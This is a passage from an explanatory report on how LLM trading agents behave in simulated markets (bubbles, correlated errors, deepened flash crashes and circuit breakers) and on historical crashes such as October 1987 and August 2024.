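The bubbles are less open to the objection that the models had memorised the experiment. Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think and o3-mini showed no sign of having done so. No model predicted that prices would approach 1,000, and most predicted a peak between 100 and 300. Running the market with reworded instructions and a different fundamental value would help separate memory from reasoning.

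### When the agents trade for themselves

Forecasting markets don't show how agents turn beliefs into orders. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had agents trade shares in an auction. Each of 20 agents starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each period with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 20 periods the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The fundamental value is therefore 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout, and the instructions state this figure.

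In each period, the agents submit limit orders, and a computer picks the price at which the most shares can change hands. Agents cannot borrow, and they cannot sell shares they do not own. An agent that thinks the price is too high can therefore sell its shares but cannot bet further on a fall.

Ouyang and Sui estimated, for 14 models combined, how the agents' forecasts depended on past returns. After an extra 10% rise in the latest period, the agents' forecasts of the price gain over the next two periods were about 3.5 percentage points higher, even though the share had a known, constant value.

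In Ouyang and Sui's most complete estimates, the same 10% rise adds 4.7 points to the expected gain over five periods and 4.4 points over ten, although they argue that the extrapolation becomes much stronger over longer horizons. The agents seem to expect a trend to last for a few periods and then stop, which is a weaker form of trend following than expecting it to continue indefinitely.

Agents that forecast larger gains were more likely to buy. When bids exceeded offers, the price tended to rise in the next period, which completed the positive feedback loop. A weaker tendency to sell shares that had gained in value, also seen in human investors, worked against this feedback. Agents with such gains were about three percentage points more likely to be net sellers.

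The price strayed much further with some models than with others. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in a very similar auction and also ran 19 markets with people. The table gives the typical gap between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap. The human figure is for the average price path across markets.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
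|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.03 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced the worst mispricing among the models, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, produced almost none, so results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Even Llama 3.1's mispricing was only about half that of the human markets, although those ran for 30 periods instead of 20, which gave mispricing more time to develop.

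Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are generally more rational than people and have only a weak tendency to form bubbles. Their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o fit this conclusion, but GPT-3.5 pushed the price steadily upwards, and xAI's Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash.

The two studies also got different results from the same models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o traded close to the share value of 14 in Henning and colleagues' auction, but several units away from it in Ouyang and Sui's. Ouyang and Sui's instructions stated the value, so not knowing it can't explain the difference. The wording of the instructions may matter, because Henning and colleagues warned agents twice that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might return only 14. Neither study tested this explanation, and chance may also have contributed because there were few runs.

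### Prompts that enlarge or shrink a bubble

Ouyang and Sui tested prompt wording in a separate experiment. They picked 20 ways of thinking that economists have linked to bubbles and, for each, wrote one prompt to encourage it and another to discourage it. Every agent in a market received the same prompt.

The published results have no stated unit, but they are most likely average prices, because the figure without a special prompt is 16.96 in every comparison. A prompt to chase price trends raised it to 22.28, and a prompt encouraging the belief that a new era had begun raised it to 22.53. A prompt discouraging extrapolation lowered it to 14.73, removing about three quarters of the overpricing.

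Most prompts had less effect. Only four of the 20 encouraging prompts clearly raised the figure, and eight of the 20 discouraging ones clearly lowered it. Encouraging agents to fear losses lowered it to 14.09, which was closer to the fundamental value than the result of any discouraging prompt.

Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require stabilising instructions in commercial trading agents. Their results show that such instructions can work when the agents have the share's exact value. In a real market, agents told to rely on fundamental value would have to estimate it, and those built on the same model may make the same mistake. A firm could also gain by leaving the instruction out if trend-following was profitable.

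Giving agents more time to reason is another possible remedy. Ouyang and Sui cite a study by Cartea and colleagues in which greater reasoning effort reduced speculation but did not eliminate it. But with Qwen3-14B, reasoning created the bubbles. The effect probably depends on whether a model uses the extra reasoning to work out the asset's value or to fit a curve to its price.

The agents' written explanations give some insight into why they traded, but they can be misleading. A DeepSeek model scored these notes and found more talk of momentum and of reselling at a higher price when the share cost more than 14. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) describes a bubble among GPT-3.5 agents that ended when one of them lowered its forecast by 2.5. The price stopped rising, and the other agents eventually followed it down. The first agent's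 explanation said that it expected the price to rise further, so the fall seems to have started with a random slip rather than a change of mind.

### Trend following in a market that stays calm

That bubble formed in a slightly different forecasting market, in which GPT-4 usually brought the price to a steady level just above 60. GPT-4 still followed trends, however. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured how strongly each agent's forecast responded to the last price change, and found that GPT-4's response was close to the human average of 0.67 and GPT-3.5's was stronger.

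Trend followers can leave the price steady in this market because they forecast only one period ahead. The pricing equation is the same as in the 2008 experiment, apart from small random shocks, but agents in that experiment forecast two periods ahead. Extending a trend in a straight line for one period means g = 1, which is just below the threshold of 1.05, so swings slowly die out. Extending it for two periods means g = 2, and the price diverges.

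del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also tested a market with negative feedback, in which a high forecast lowers the price, as in Brock and Hommes's farm market. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 showed clear trend following there. People reached the steady price within about ten periods, GPT-4 in 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 in about 25. The models thus followed trends in the market where trends tend to continue, although their instructions had told them which kind of feedback to expect.

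Research on herding also appears to point to stability. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models. In these experiments, each participant has some private information about an asset and sees what earlier participants did. The models relied mainly on their private information and made more rational decisions than people.

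*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same research. Language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. They ignored it to copy others in at most 9% of decisions, compared with roughly 20% for people. When instructed to maximise profit, the models began to copy others when this was profitable. However, they still missed most of these opportunities and also copied more often when it was not profitable.

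Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles, but this follows only if bubbles come from traders copying one another. In Saxena and colleagues' market, no agent has private information or sees what the others forecast. All six see the same past prices and extrapolate them in similar ways, so their responses are correlated, and the pricing equation turns their forecasts into a bubble. A model that does not copy other traders can therefore still follow a trend they have created.

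Language models do copy in some settings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which models largely repeated whatever analyst rating appeared in a company report, even a fake one. Whether they trust their own information may depend on who offers the alternative, another trader or an apparent expert.

The mix of models in a market also affects how far prices stray. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with all six of their models trading together. The price stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third formed a bubble, though a smaller one than people typically produce. Ouyang and Sui split some markets evenly between two models. Pairing a bubble-prone model with a steadier one often reduced the mispricing, but in some pairs the price strayed about as far as it did with the bubble-prone model alone. Testing a model in a market of its own therefore cannot establish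 how it will affect a market that contains other models.

### Larger markets and simpler ones

TwinMarket simulates a larger market, with up to 1,000 LLM investors. According to the same survey, optimistic beliefs spread among them and created self-fulfilling bubbles. This is closer to herding than anything in the six-agent markets. The simulated returns also had frequent extreme values and volatility clustering, as real returns do. But models without any AI produce the same statistical patterns, so these patterns are weak evidence of how real LLM traders would behave.

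In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira simulated a market of LLM traders and found that similar prompts led to correlated behaviour, which could threaten stability. Ouyang and Sui similarly found that a single prompt given to every agent can shift the whole market.

Markets can also miss the right price without a bubble. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tests double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers. Prices and trades approached the competitive outcome less reliably with LLM agents than with people. Language models therefore do not trade more rationally than people in every market design.

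### Chaos and delay remain open

These experiments support two parts of the adaptive belief models. Language models can switch to a forecasting rule that predicts better, and their extrapolation can feed back into the price and enlarge a bubble. Both can happen without a designer directly rewarding trend following, although the forecasting markets do reward agents for predicting one another.

None of the experiments tested for chaos. The 50 runs of the mixed market ended very differently, but every run used different random numbers to generate the agents' answers, so chance alone could have caused the differences without chaos. A proper test would repeat a run with the same random numbers and a slightly different starting price, then measure how quickly the two price paths separate. The auctions are poorly suited to this test because they round prices down to whole numbers, which either erases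 a small difference or turns it into a large one.

None of these experiments varied the delay either. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues varied what they call memory, the number of its own previous answers each agent could see, and GPT-4's price settled only when that number was at least three. But the agents always saw the full price history, so varying memory changed neither the age of the latest price nor the averaging window. Comparing the experiments that forecast one and two periods ahead suggests that the delay may matter, but those experiments also used different models and instructions.

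In theory, a one-period delay should make the 2008 market unstable at much weaker levels of trend following. If every agent saw each price one period later than it does now and still added g times the last known change, the threshold for g would drop from 1.05 to 0.025. Above that threshold, the price would alternate between too high and too low in ever larger swings. Real agents would probably notice this regular pattern and change their forecasts. An experimenter could test this by withholding the latest price from the same six models and leaving everything else unchanged.

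## Can many AI agents deepen a crash that starts elsewhere?

In one simulated market, 400 LLM agents nearly doubled the size of a crash they had not started, because their model tended to sell after prices fell. When 400 agents built on another model were used instead, the crash was unchanged. Adding more agents does not average out such behaviour, because agents that share models and information also share many of their mistakes.

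### Why a hundred agents can count as two

If a hundred traders misjudge a price independently, some buy too much, others sell too much, and most of the mistakes cancel. Mistakes that they share do not cancel. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the variance of the average error of N agents:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. The first term shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows. The second term, ρσ², does not depend on N, so adding agents cannot reduce the total below it.

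To estimate these numbers, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading situations that differed in mispricing, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They subtracted the part of each model's order that responded to the gap between price and value. The remainder is the "error" in the formula, although some of it may be a sensible response to other information. The error's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48.

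With 100 agents, the formula gives a variance of 0.0101 if they are correlated in this way and 0.0002 if they are independent. The typical size of the average error, which is the square root of the variance, is about seven times larger for the correlated agents. It is about the same as for two independent agents, and using a thousand correlated agents would barely reduce it.

The same reasoning gives an effective number of independent agents, N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to factual questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. The measured effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 whether 5 or 40 copies took part. Pairs of different models had a correlation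 of 0.40, which would make ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. However, the questions test common misconceptions, so the results may overstate how often models are wrong together.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.96, between the errors in daily stock recommendations that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made between February and November 2026. This makes the three models worth 1.03 independent models. But they disagree more often than the correlation suggests. It excludes every day on which one of the models recommended holding the share, and in about 97% of the remaining cases all three recommended buying, so they were bound to be right or wrong together. Across all its recommendations, DeepSeek recommended selling more than a quarter of the time.

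Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models had more strongly correlated errors, while coming from the same company made no clear difference. Using models from a variety of suppliers may therefore not be a reliable safeguard. The evidence is thin, though, because the 21 pairs they compared all come from the same seven models.

### Shared judgement can help or harm

Correlation harms a market only when the shared judgement is wrong. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market that mixed LLM agents with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90, and the LLM agents saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of that value. The price stayed closer to the value as LLM agents replaced more of the random traders. With LLM agents alone, the average gap between price and value was about $1.30 to $2.10, depending on the model.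 The models that traded most heavily on a given gap kept the price closest to the value.

In a second experiment, every agent also read commentary in each round. When the comments were mixed, the LLM agents still kept the price closer to value than the random traders did. When all the comments claimed that the estimate of value was 25–30% too high, having more LLM agents moved the price further from value. With LLM agents alone, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

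This result is less surprising because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower figure. It also doesn't test the variance formula directly. Ross and colleagues changed the proportion of LLM agents rather than the population size, and the comments pushed every agent's estimate in one direction instead of making it vary. Adding agents does not reduce this kind of bias.

### Selling together without copying

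AI agents can sell together without copying one another, so Hansen and Lee's finding that language models seldom copy other traders gives little reassurance that agents won't deepen a crash. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 LLM agents $100,000 each in paper accounts, which record imaginary trades at live market prices. The agents came from four model families and traded in groups of ten for seven days in October 2026. Some groups could read one another's messages or notes, and others were isolated.

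All 50 agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, whether or not they could communicate. Five isolated agents bought them at the same price in the same second. Those five had no information about one another, so their purchases were a correlated response.

Agents in the communicating groups more often sold the same share at around the same time. In the isolated groups, 14–53% of sales took place within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same share, compared with 40–91% in the communicating groups. In all 16 cases, the figure was higher for the communicating group than for the isolated group of the same model. Yet seeing a new message had no detectable effect on an agent's trades that morning. Fayaz and colleagues think the agents were carrying out plans they had shared on earlier days. Some of the difference may be chance, because there was only one group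 for each combination of model and setting. The trades were also imaginary, so we can't tell how the sales would have affected prices.

Using a mix of models does not guarantee a mix of orders either. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) ran markets with five agents from each of three model families and changed only the wording of the news. When an announcement of layoffs included an explanation, the Mistral agents' share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the market went from net selling to net buying. In another event, rewording the news changed which models traded but left net orders almost the same. The models in use were the same throughout, so a regulator who counted them would have missed both changes.

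Evidence from real orders is still lacking. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applies the standard market-wide measures of herding to agents in live trading.

### A 2010-sized fall with language models in the market

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* comes closest to testing whether LLM agents would make a flash crash worse. It first measured how three models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model saw a share's price over the last five minutes and its own holding of 300 shares, and had to buy, sell or hold. The price change ranged from −6% to +6%, and the shares were either newly bought or already down 3%.

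Without any news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its holding was already losing money. Gemini was inconsistent, often buying after a fall if its shares were new, as a contrarian would, but sometimes selling if they had lost value. When the models sold, they nearly always sold everything.

The next experiment put agents with these habits into the simulated market described earlier, in which an outside program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes and the price falls 9.2%. A second version used a gentler sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as a published LLM trading system takes to decide. The table gives the average deepest fall.

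| Agents in the market | Gentler sale | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek | 6.7% | 17.3% |

In the larger crash, the DeepSeek agents sold two thirds of their shares at least 5% below value, which left their investors 6.9% worse off than if they had held on. A market with equal numbers of all three models fell 12.8%, close to the average of the three separate results. Mixing the models thus diluted the DeepSeek agents' selling, but the other agents did little to offset it.

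In a separate test, false news that many agents read at once caused a crash with any of the three models, including Luna.

The Luna agents' calm trading depends on their instructions. Giving them a mix of five investor personalities, including a momentum trader, deepened the larger fall from 9.2% to 12.7%. Results from three inexpensive models with one main prompt are therefore weak evidence of how other models, or the same models in a commercial product, would behave.

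The agents' chances of selling are also fixed for each combination of price change, holding and news. They come from nine answers per combination tested, with estimates for combinations in between. Redrawing those answers at random changed the DeepSeek result only slightly, to between 15.8% and 18.1%. But no agent can detect that others are selling, or learn from one crash that the price recovers. A real model might hold on because it expects a recovery, or it might try to sell before others do.

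The figure of 400 agents applies only to this simulated market, where selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, as is typical of a thinly traded share. A market ten times as deep would need roughly ten times as many agents for the same effect. On the other hand, the simulated value traders never run out of money or become too afraid to buy, whereas many buyers withdrew in the Flash Crash.

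### Faster agents do more damage

In the simulation, the crash was deeper when agents made decisions more often. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall was 17.3% when they decided every 240 seconds, 24.6% when they decided every 120 seconds, and 35.9% when they decided every 60 seconds. If slow reactions were the cause, faster agents would have done less harm.

The reason is how quickly the same shares reach the market. The outside program alone sells about 733 shares a second, and value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar of underpricing. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares within 240 seconds, they add 500 shares a second, and the price has to fall by about 1,233/80, or $15.40, for value traders to absorb all the selling. The next table repeats this calculation for the other cases.

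| Agents | Seconds between decisions | Shares they can sell per second | Calculated fall | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 240 | 250 | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 240 | 500 | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 240 | 1,000 | 21.7% | 23.7% |
| 400 | 120 | 1,000 | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 400 | 60 | 2,000 | 34.2% | 35.9% |

Doubling the number of agents has almost the same effect as halving the time between decisions. The simulated falls are slightly deeper than the calculated ones, probably because sales arrive in lumps of 300 shares and sometimes bunch together by chance.

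A shorter interval here also means a shorter delay, because an order reaches the market only after the agent finishes reasoning. At 240 seconds, most of the agents' sales arrive near the end of the outside program. Faster agents sell while the program is still fully active. This fits the simple delay equations, in which delay causes instability only if it affects the orders that correct the price. The DeepSeek agents' orders push the price further from value, so delaying them limits the damage.

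The test covers only intervals of up to four minutes, so it cannot show whether the effect would reverse at longer intervals, as it does in the models where a market loses and regains stability. It also leaves the value traders' speed unchanged, so it does not rule out that slow agents that buy underpriced shares could make a crash worse by buying too late.

When agents ran at different speeds, each with its own interval of 60 to 600 seconds, the fall was 13.3% instead of 17.3%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders reduced it to 11.2%.

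### Why a halt helps and a stop-loss hurts

The most effective remedy in the simulation was a rule outside the language model. If the price drops unusually far within a minute, the rule blocks all the agents' orders for ten minutes, including those already on their way. In the simulation, a drop of roughly 16 cents on a $100 share triggers it. The outside sale triggers the rule before the agents have sold much, so their 120,000 shares stay off the market while value traders absorb the rest. With the rule in place, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents shrank to 9.2%, the same as with no agents.

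Such a sensitive rule also halts trading when there is no shock, because the agents' own trades can move the price far enough to trigger it. In one such hour, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents.

A second rule bans an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding. Like the first, it brought the larger fall back to 9.2%, and it reduced the gentler one from 6.7% to 3.3%. The rule may have worked partly because 3% is also the loss at which the authors measured DeepSeek's readiness to sell. Agents that sold after a 1% loss would have done so before the ban applied.

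A stop-loss order uses the same trigger but sells the shares instead of keeping them. In the simulation, stop-loss orders turned 400 of 450 shocks into price collapses of more than 50%. The futures exchange's safeguard was meant to interrupt this chain reaction in 2010. The 400 agents together hold 120,000 shares. Selling them all at once would cut a $100 share price by $48 even in a calm market, and the simulated price becomes up to five times as sensitive when volatility rises. Halting the agents' other orders did not help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the halt.

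That collapse is so large partly because the simulation uses a simple price-impact rule, in which doubling a sale at least doubles the fall in price. Under the square-root law, the price would fall less.

Exchanges' own pauses worked less well than the automatic halt. US rules keep a large company's share price within a band around its average over the last five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. With this rule, the crash with 400 DeepSeek agents was 12.9% deep, still well above 9.2%. The agents' orders wait during a pause and go ahead afterwards, whereas the automatic halt blocks them.

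Halting the agents still allowed the share price to fall when the share's true value fell. After an 8% drop in true value, 400 agents without controls pushed the price roughly another 10% below the new value. With the halt and the trading ban, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

### AI-managed savings in past crashes

Wealth management has automatic rules that work like slower stop-losses, selling shares when markets become risky. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models what would happen if AI agents ran such rules for many savers. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US companies, adjusts its client's investments and checks their risk every day.

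Half the agents follow a volatility target. For a client who normally has 60% in shares, the target is 12% a year, so if the agent's estimate of the portfolio's volatility doubles to 24%, it sells half the shares. In addition, 30% of agents halve a client's holdings after a loss of 15% from the peak, and buy back once the client has recovered half that loss. Agents also trade more after large market moves, because that is when clients open the app.

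Kohli used share returns from 1990 to 2022 and based the agents' choice of models on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market. The correlation between different models' views, 0.48, comes from Ross and colleagues. Selling moves prices according to the square-root law, and the effect fades by 5% a day. Kohli assumes that agents manage 5% of the market in the main case, and between 1% and 15% across all cases.

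To see how the agents would have affected past crises, Kohli replayed the actual returns and added agents managing 10% of the market. Each fall is the drop from peak to trough in an index that weights the 20 companies equally.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change with agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | 2.5 deeper |
| 2000–01 dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.1 deeper |
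| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 shallower |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 deeper |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.9 deeper |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | 8.6 deeper |
| 2022 decline | 17.8% | 0.2 shallower |

The changes for 2018 and 2022 are too small to distinguish from zero. The agents do the most harm in a fast crash like the one in 2020, when volatility jumps and many of them sell within days. In a long decline like the one in 2008, they sell early and start buying back before the low point. If agents managed 5% of the market, they would deepen the 2020 fall by 6.1 points. Doubling their share to 10% would increase that effect by only about 40%, as the square-root law implies.

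These figures describe a scenario, and Kohli notes that data on such agents' trading do not yet exist at scale. The simulated agents follow written rules rather than asking a language model. Nobody in the model buys when the agents' selling pushes prices too low, which probably makes the falls too deep. The replay also treats the historical returns as if they reflected only news, but real investors with similar rules were already selling in 2020.

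Kohli finds that the whole market falls when risk rules make many agents sell shares at the same time, whereas the agents' views mostly move money from one share to another. Spreading clients evenly over ten AI providers therefore did nothing to reduce market-wide selling, even though the effective-number formula treats the agents' views as equivalent to those of only about two independent investors. Having several providers does help when one of them makes a mistake. If the largest provider's model were wrongly pessimistic for five days, the market would drop by about 1.05% at today's concentration, but by 0.19% if clients were spread evenly over ten providers.

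The agents' speed also affects how far prices fall. Kohli compared them with an older kind of automated adviser that acts on the same views but reviews each client once a month, with different clients on different days. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the AI agents pushed prices down about 1.5 to 1.9 times as far as the older advisers did. The two differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, but spreading each of the AI agents' trades over ten days reduced the fall by 36%.

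Giving agents different risk limits worked better, with a reduction of 52%. Combining varied limits with trades spread over five days and a cap on total selling increased the reduction to 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. The best remedy depends on the trading rule the agents follow. Varied limits work well when agents target a level of volatility, because they all see the same rise in volatility and would otherwise respond alike. When agents sell after a loss, spreading out the sales works better, because each large sale can cause the losses that trigger the next.

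## What do other crashes and today's markets show?

The simulated savers in Kohli's study sell shares because the market has fallen. Many US pension funds followed a similar rule in October 1987, and the crash that month fits the trend-following explanation better than the Flash Crash does. AI agents still seem to do little trading on their own.

### A rule that sold as prices fell

Portfolio insurance was a programme of trades meant to keep a fund's value above a chosen floor. In a simple version, the fund holds shares worth a fixed multiple of its cushion, the gap between its total value and the floor. A fund worth $100 million, with a floor of $80 million and a multiple of 3, has a cushion of $20 million, so it holds $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, it loses $6 million and the cushion shrinks to $14 million. The fund can now hold only $42 million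 in shares, but its shares are worth $54 million, so it sells $12 million of them.

The same rule buys after a rise. A portfolio insurer is therefore a trend follower, even though its aim is to limit losses rather than forecast prices.

Suppose insurers hold $60 billion of shares between them. Every 1% fall then makes them sell $1.2 billion. If sales of that size lower the price by half a percent, they trigger another $0.6 billion of sales, and so on, until the first 1% fall has become 2%. If the $1.2 billion of sales lowers the price by 1% or more, the fall continues until the insurers stop selling or other buyers step in.

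A presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady published its report on the 1987 crash in January 1988. The Brady report estimated that $60–90 billion was under portfolio insurance. The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, when bad US trade figures pushed up interest rates and a proposed tax law hurt the shares of takeover targets. By Friday's close, the market was down about 10%. Portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion by then, although their formulas called for sales of at least $12 billion.

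On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index lost 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Insurers sold about $4 billion of index futures, more than 40% of the day's futures volume excluding the exchange's own floor traders, and three of them sold nearly $2 billion of shares. The report concluded that mechanical selling, regardless of price, by insurers and a few mutual funds turned a decline into a crash. Other institutions made the crash worse by selling early, because they could guess that the insurers had more to sell.

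In the simple delay equations, delay only slows this kind of selling. In 1987, however, late orders built up over a weekend, and everyone knew roughly how large the backlog was. Under the rule in the example, Monday's fall would have required another $17 billion of sales on top of the backlog of at least $8 billion. The portfolio insurers sold only about $6 billion, so the crash would probably have been deeper if they had followed their formulas.

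The index was also out of date on Monday, because many large shares did not open for the first hour and it still counted them at Friday's prices. Futures therefore looked far cheaper than shares, which discouraged people from selling shares through the futures market. In *One Market? Stocks, Futures, and Options During October 1987* (1992), Allan Kleidon and Robert Whaley blamed most of the gap between the two markets on the New York Stock Exchange's overloaded order system.

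### How much of the 1987 crash did insurance cause?

Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, who had invented portfolio insurance and ran a firm that sold it, argued in *Comments on the Market Crash* (1988) that the insurers traded too little to deserve the blame. The insurers' $6 billion of sales was about 15% of the roughly $40 billion traded in shares and index futures that Monday. But the effect of those sales depended on their size relative to what longer-term buyers were willing to take, so total volume is a poor measure of it, as it was for the mutual fund's sale in 2010.

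Richard Roll raised an objection that is harder to answer in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), which compared 23 national markets. All fell that month, 19 by more than 20%, and only four fell less than the US market in local currency. Markets in the five countries where computer-directed trading was common fell about 21% on average, against 28% in the others. Portfolio insurance can't have been necessary for a crash if markets without it also crashed. It could still have deepened the US crash, and sellers abroad may have been reacting to the three days of falls in New York.

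Robert Shiller posted questionnaires to investors in the week of the October 1987 crash and received nearly 900 replies. No news story that weekend explained what the investors did. In *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (1987), he reported that past price patterns had influenced many of them, and that portfolio insurance was only a small part of the selling planned for when prices fell. This weakens the case for blaming portfolio insurance but strengthens the case for blaming trend following in general. However, survey answers given days after a frightening event are not very reliable.

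Gerard Gennotte and Leland's *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990) offers a theory of how modest selling could do so much damage. It models investors who learn about a share's value partly from its price. If they don't know that insurers are selling by formula, they take the falling price as a sign of bad news and lower their estimates of the share's value, so they hold back when they should be buying. The price can then drop suddenly to a much lower level. If the insurers announce their sales in advance, the effect is far smaller.

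None of this looks like the repeating cycle of an adaptive belief model. The Dow regained about 6% on Tuesday and 10% on Wednesday, but took nearly two years to return to its August 1987 peak. Because prices did not recover quickly, it is hard to tell how much of the fall was overshooting and how much was a correction of overpricing. Portfolio insurance is good evidence for the models' feedback from falling prices to selling, but not for the switching or the chaos.

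### Forced selling since 2024

On Monday 5 August 2024, Japan's Nikkei share index fell 12.4%, its worst day since 1987. It rose 10.2% the next day. The Bank of Japan had raised interest rates the previous Wednesday, and weak US employment figures followed on Friday. Many investors had borrowed yen cheaply to buy assets that paid more elsewhere, a strategy known as a carry trade. When the yen rose, their debts grew. Some had to sell assets and buy yen to repay, which pushed the yen up further.

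Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, gave this account in *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*. Trend-following funds had reasons to trade in the same direction, since a yen that stops falling and starts to rise is a signal to buy it. But public data do not distinguish well between investors who sell to meet a lender's demand and those who sell because a trend has turned, since both make the same trade.

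The VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility computed from option prices, also gave a misleading signal during the episode. It jumped above 65 before US trading opened. Karamfil Todorov and Grigory Vilkov found in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* that much of the jump came from dealers quoting buying and selling prices that were very far apart, while little trading took place. A program that cut its holdings whenever the VIX rose would have been responding largely to those quotes, much as the fund's program in 2010 responded to volume that did not represent willing buyers.

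Cryptocurrency exchanges use software that automatically sells traders' holdings when prices fall far enough. A trader who puts down $100 can hold $1,000 of bitcoin, and if the price falls by a little less than 10%, the exchange closes the position. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within a day, according to the data company CoinGlass, and bitcoin lost over 10% in hours. The $19 billion overstates the selling pressure, because it includes bets on falling prices and counts the borrowed money behind positions. The evidence is also weaker than the 1987 audit, because no regulator has published trades by account.

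In a slower case, hedge funds reducing their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, and so a fall in bond prices, according to market contacts cited in the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The report notes that such funds pursue similar strategies across many countries. However, the damage did not spread far, and trading in UK government bonds stayed orderly.

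In each of these cases, an outside event came first and a selling rule then made the fall larger. Borrowing added to the falls at least as much as trend following did. Unlike a trend follower, an investor whose lender demands repayment can't choose to wait before selling.

### Trends that lead to the right price

Trend following can also move a price towards value. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110, but the price at first rises only to $104 because many investors are slow to react. A trend follower who buys at $104 brings the price closer to $110. The buying does harm only if it continues after the price reaches $110.

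Tobias Moskowitz, Yao Hua Ooi and Lasse Pedersen found signs of both stages in *Time series momentum* (2012). Across 58 futures and currency contracts, a contract's return over the past year tended to continue for up to another year, then partly reversed. The continuation is consistent with a slow reaction to news and the reversal with overshooting, but neither shows that trend followers caused the pattern.

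Account records give more direct evidence. *Speculators, Prices, and Market Volatility* (2016), by Celso Brunetti, Bahattin Büyükşahin and Jeffrey Harris, uses US regulators' daily data on different groups of futures traders from 2005 to 2009, a period that includes the financial crisis. It reports that hedge funds tended to buy on days when prices rose and sell on days when they fell, yet volatility was lower when these funds were more active. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who trades in the direction of price moves destabilises prices. However, daily data can't show what happens within a few minutes, and a finding about average days may not hold in a panic.

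Whether trend-following destabilises a market probably depends mainly on the size of the trades relative to the other side of the market, as it does in the models. In 1987, portfolio insurers tried within hours to sell several billion dollars more than anyone wanted to buy. A trend-following fund that trades a small part of a deep market over several weeks can find enough traders to take the other side.

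### What trading halts do

The Brady report recommended coordinated trading halts, and US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988. The fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger them. Regulators then added rules for single shares. From June 2010, a 10% move within five minutes halted trading in a large company's shares for five minutes. From December, market makers could no longer post stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent.

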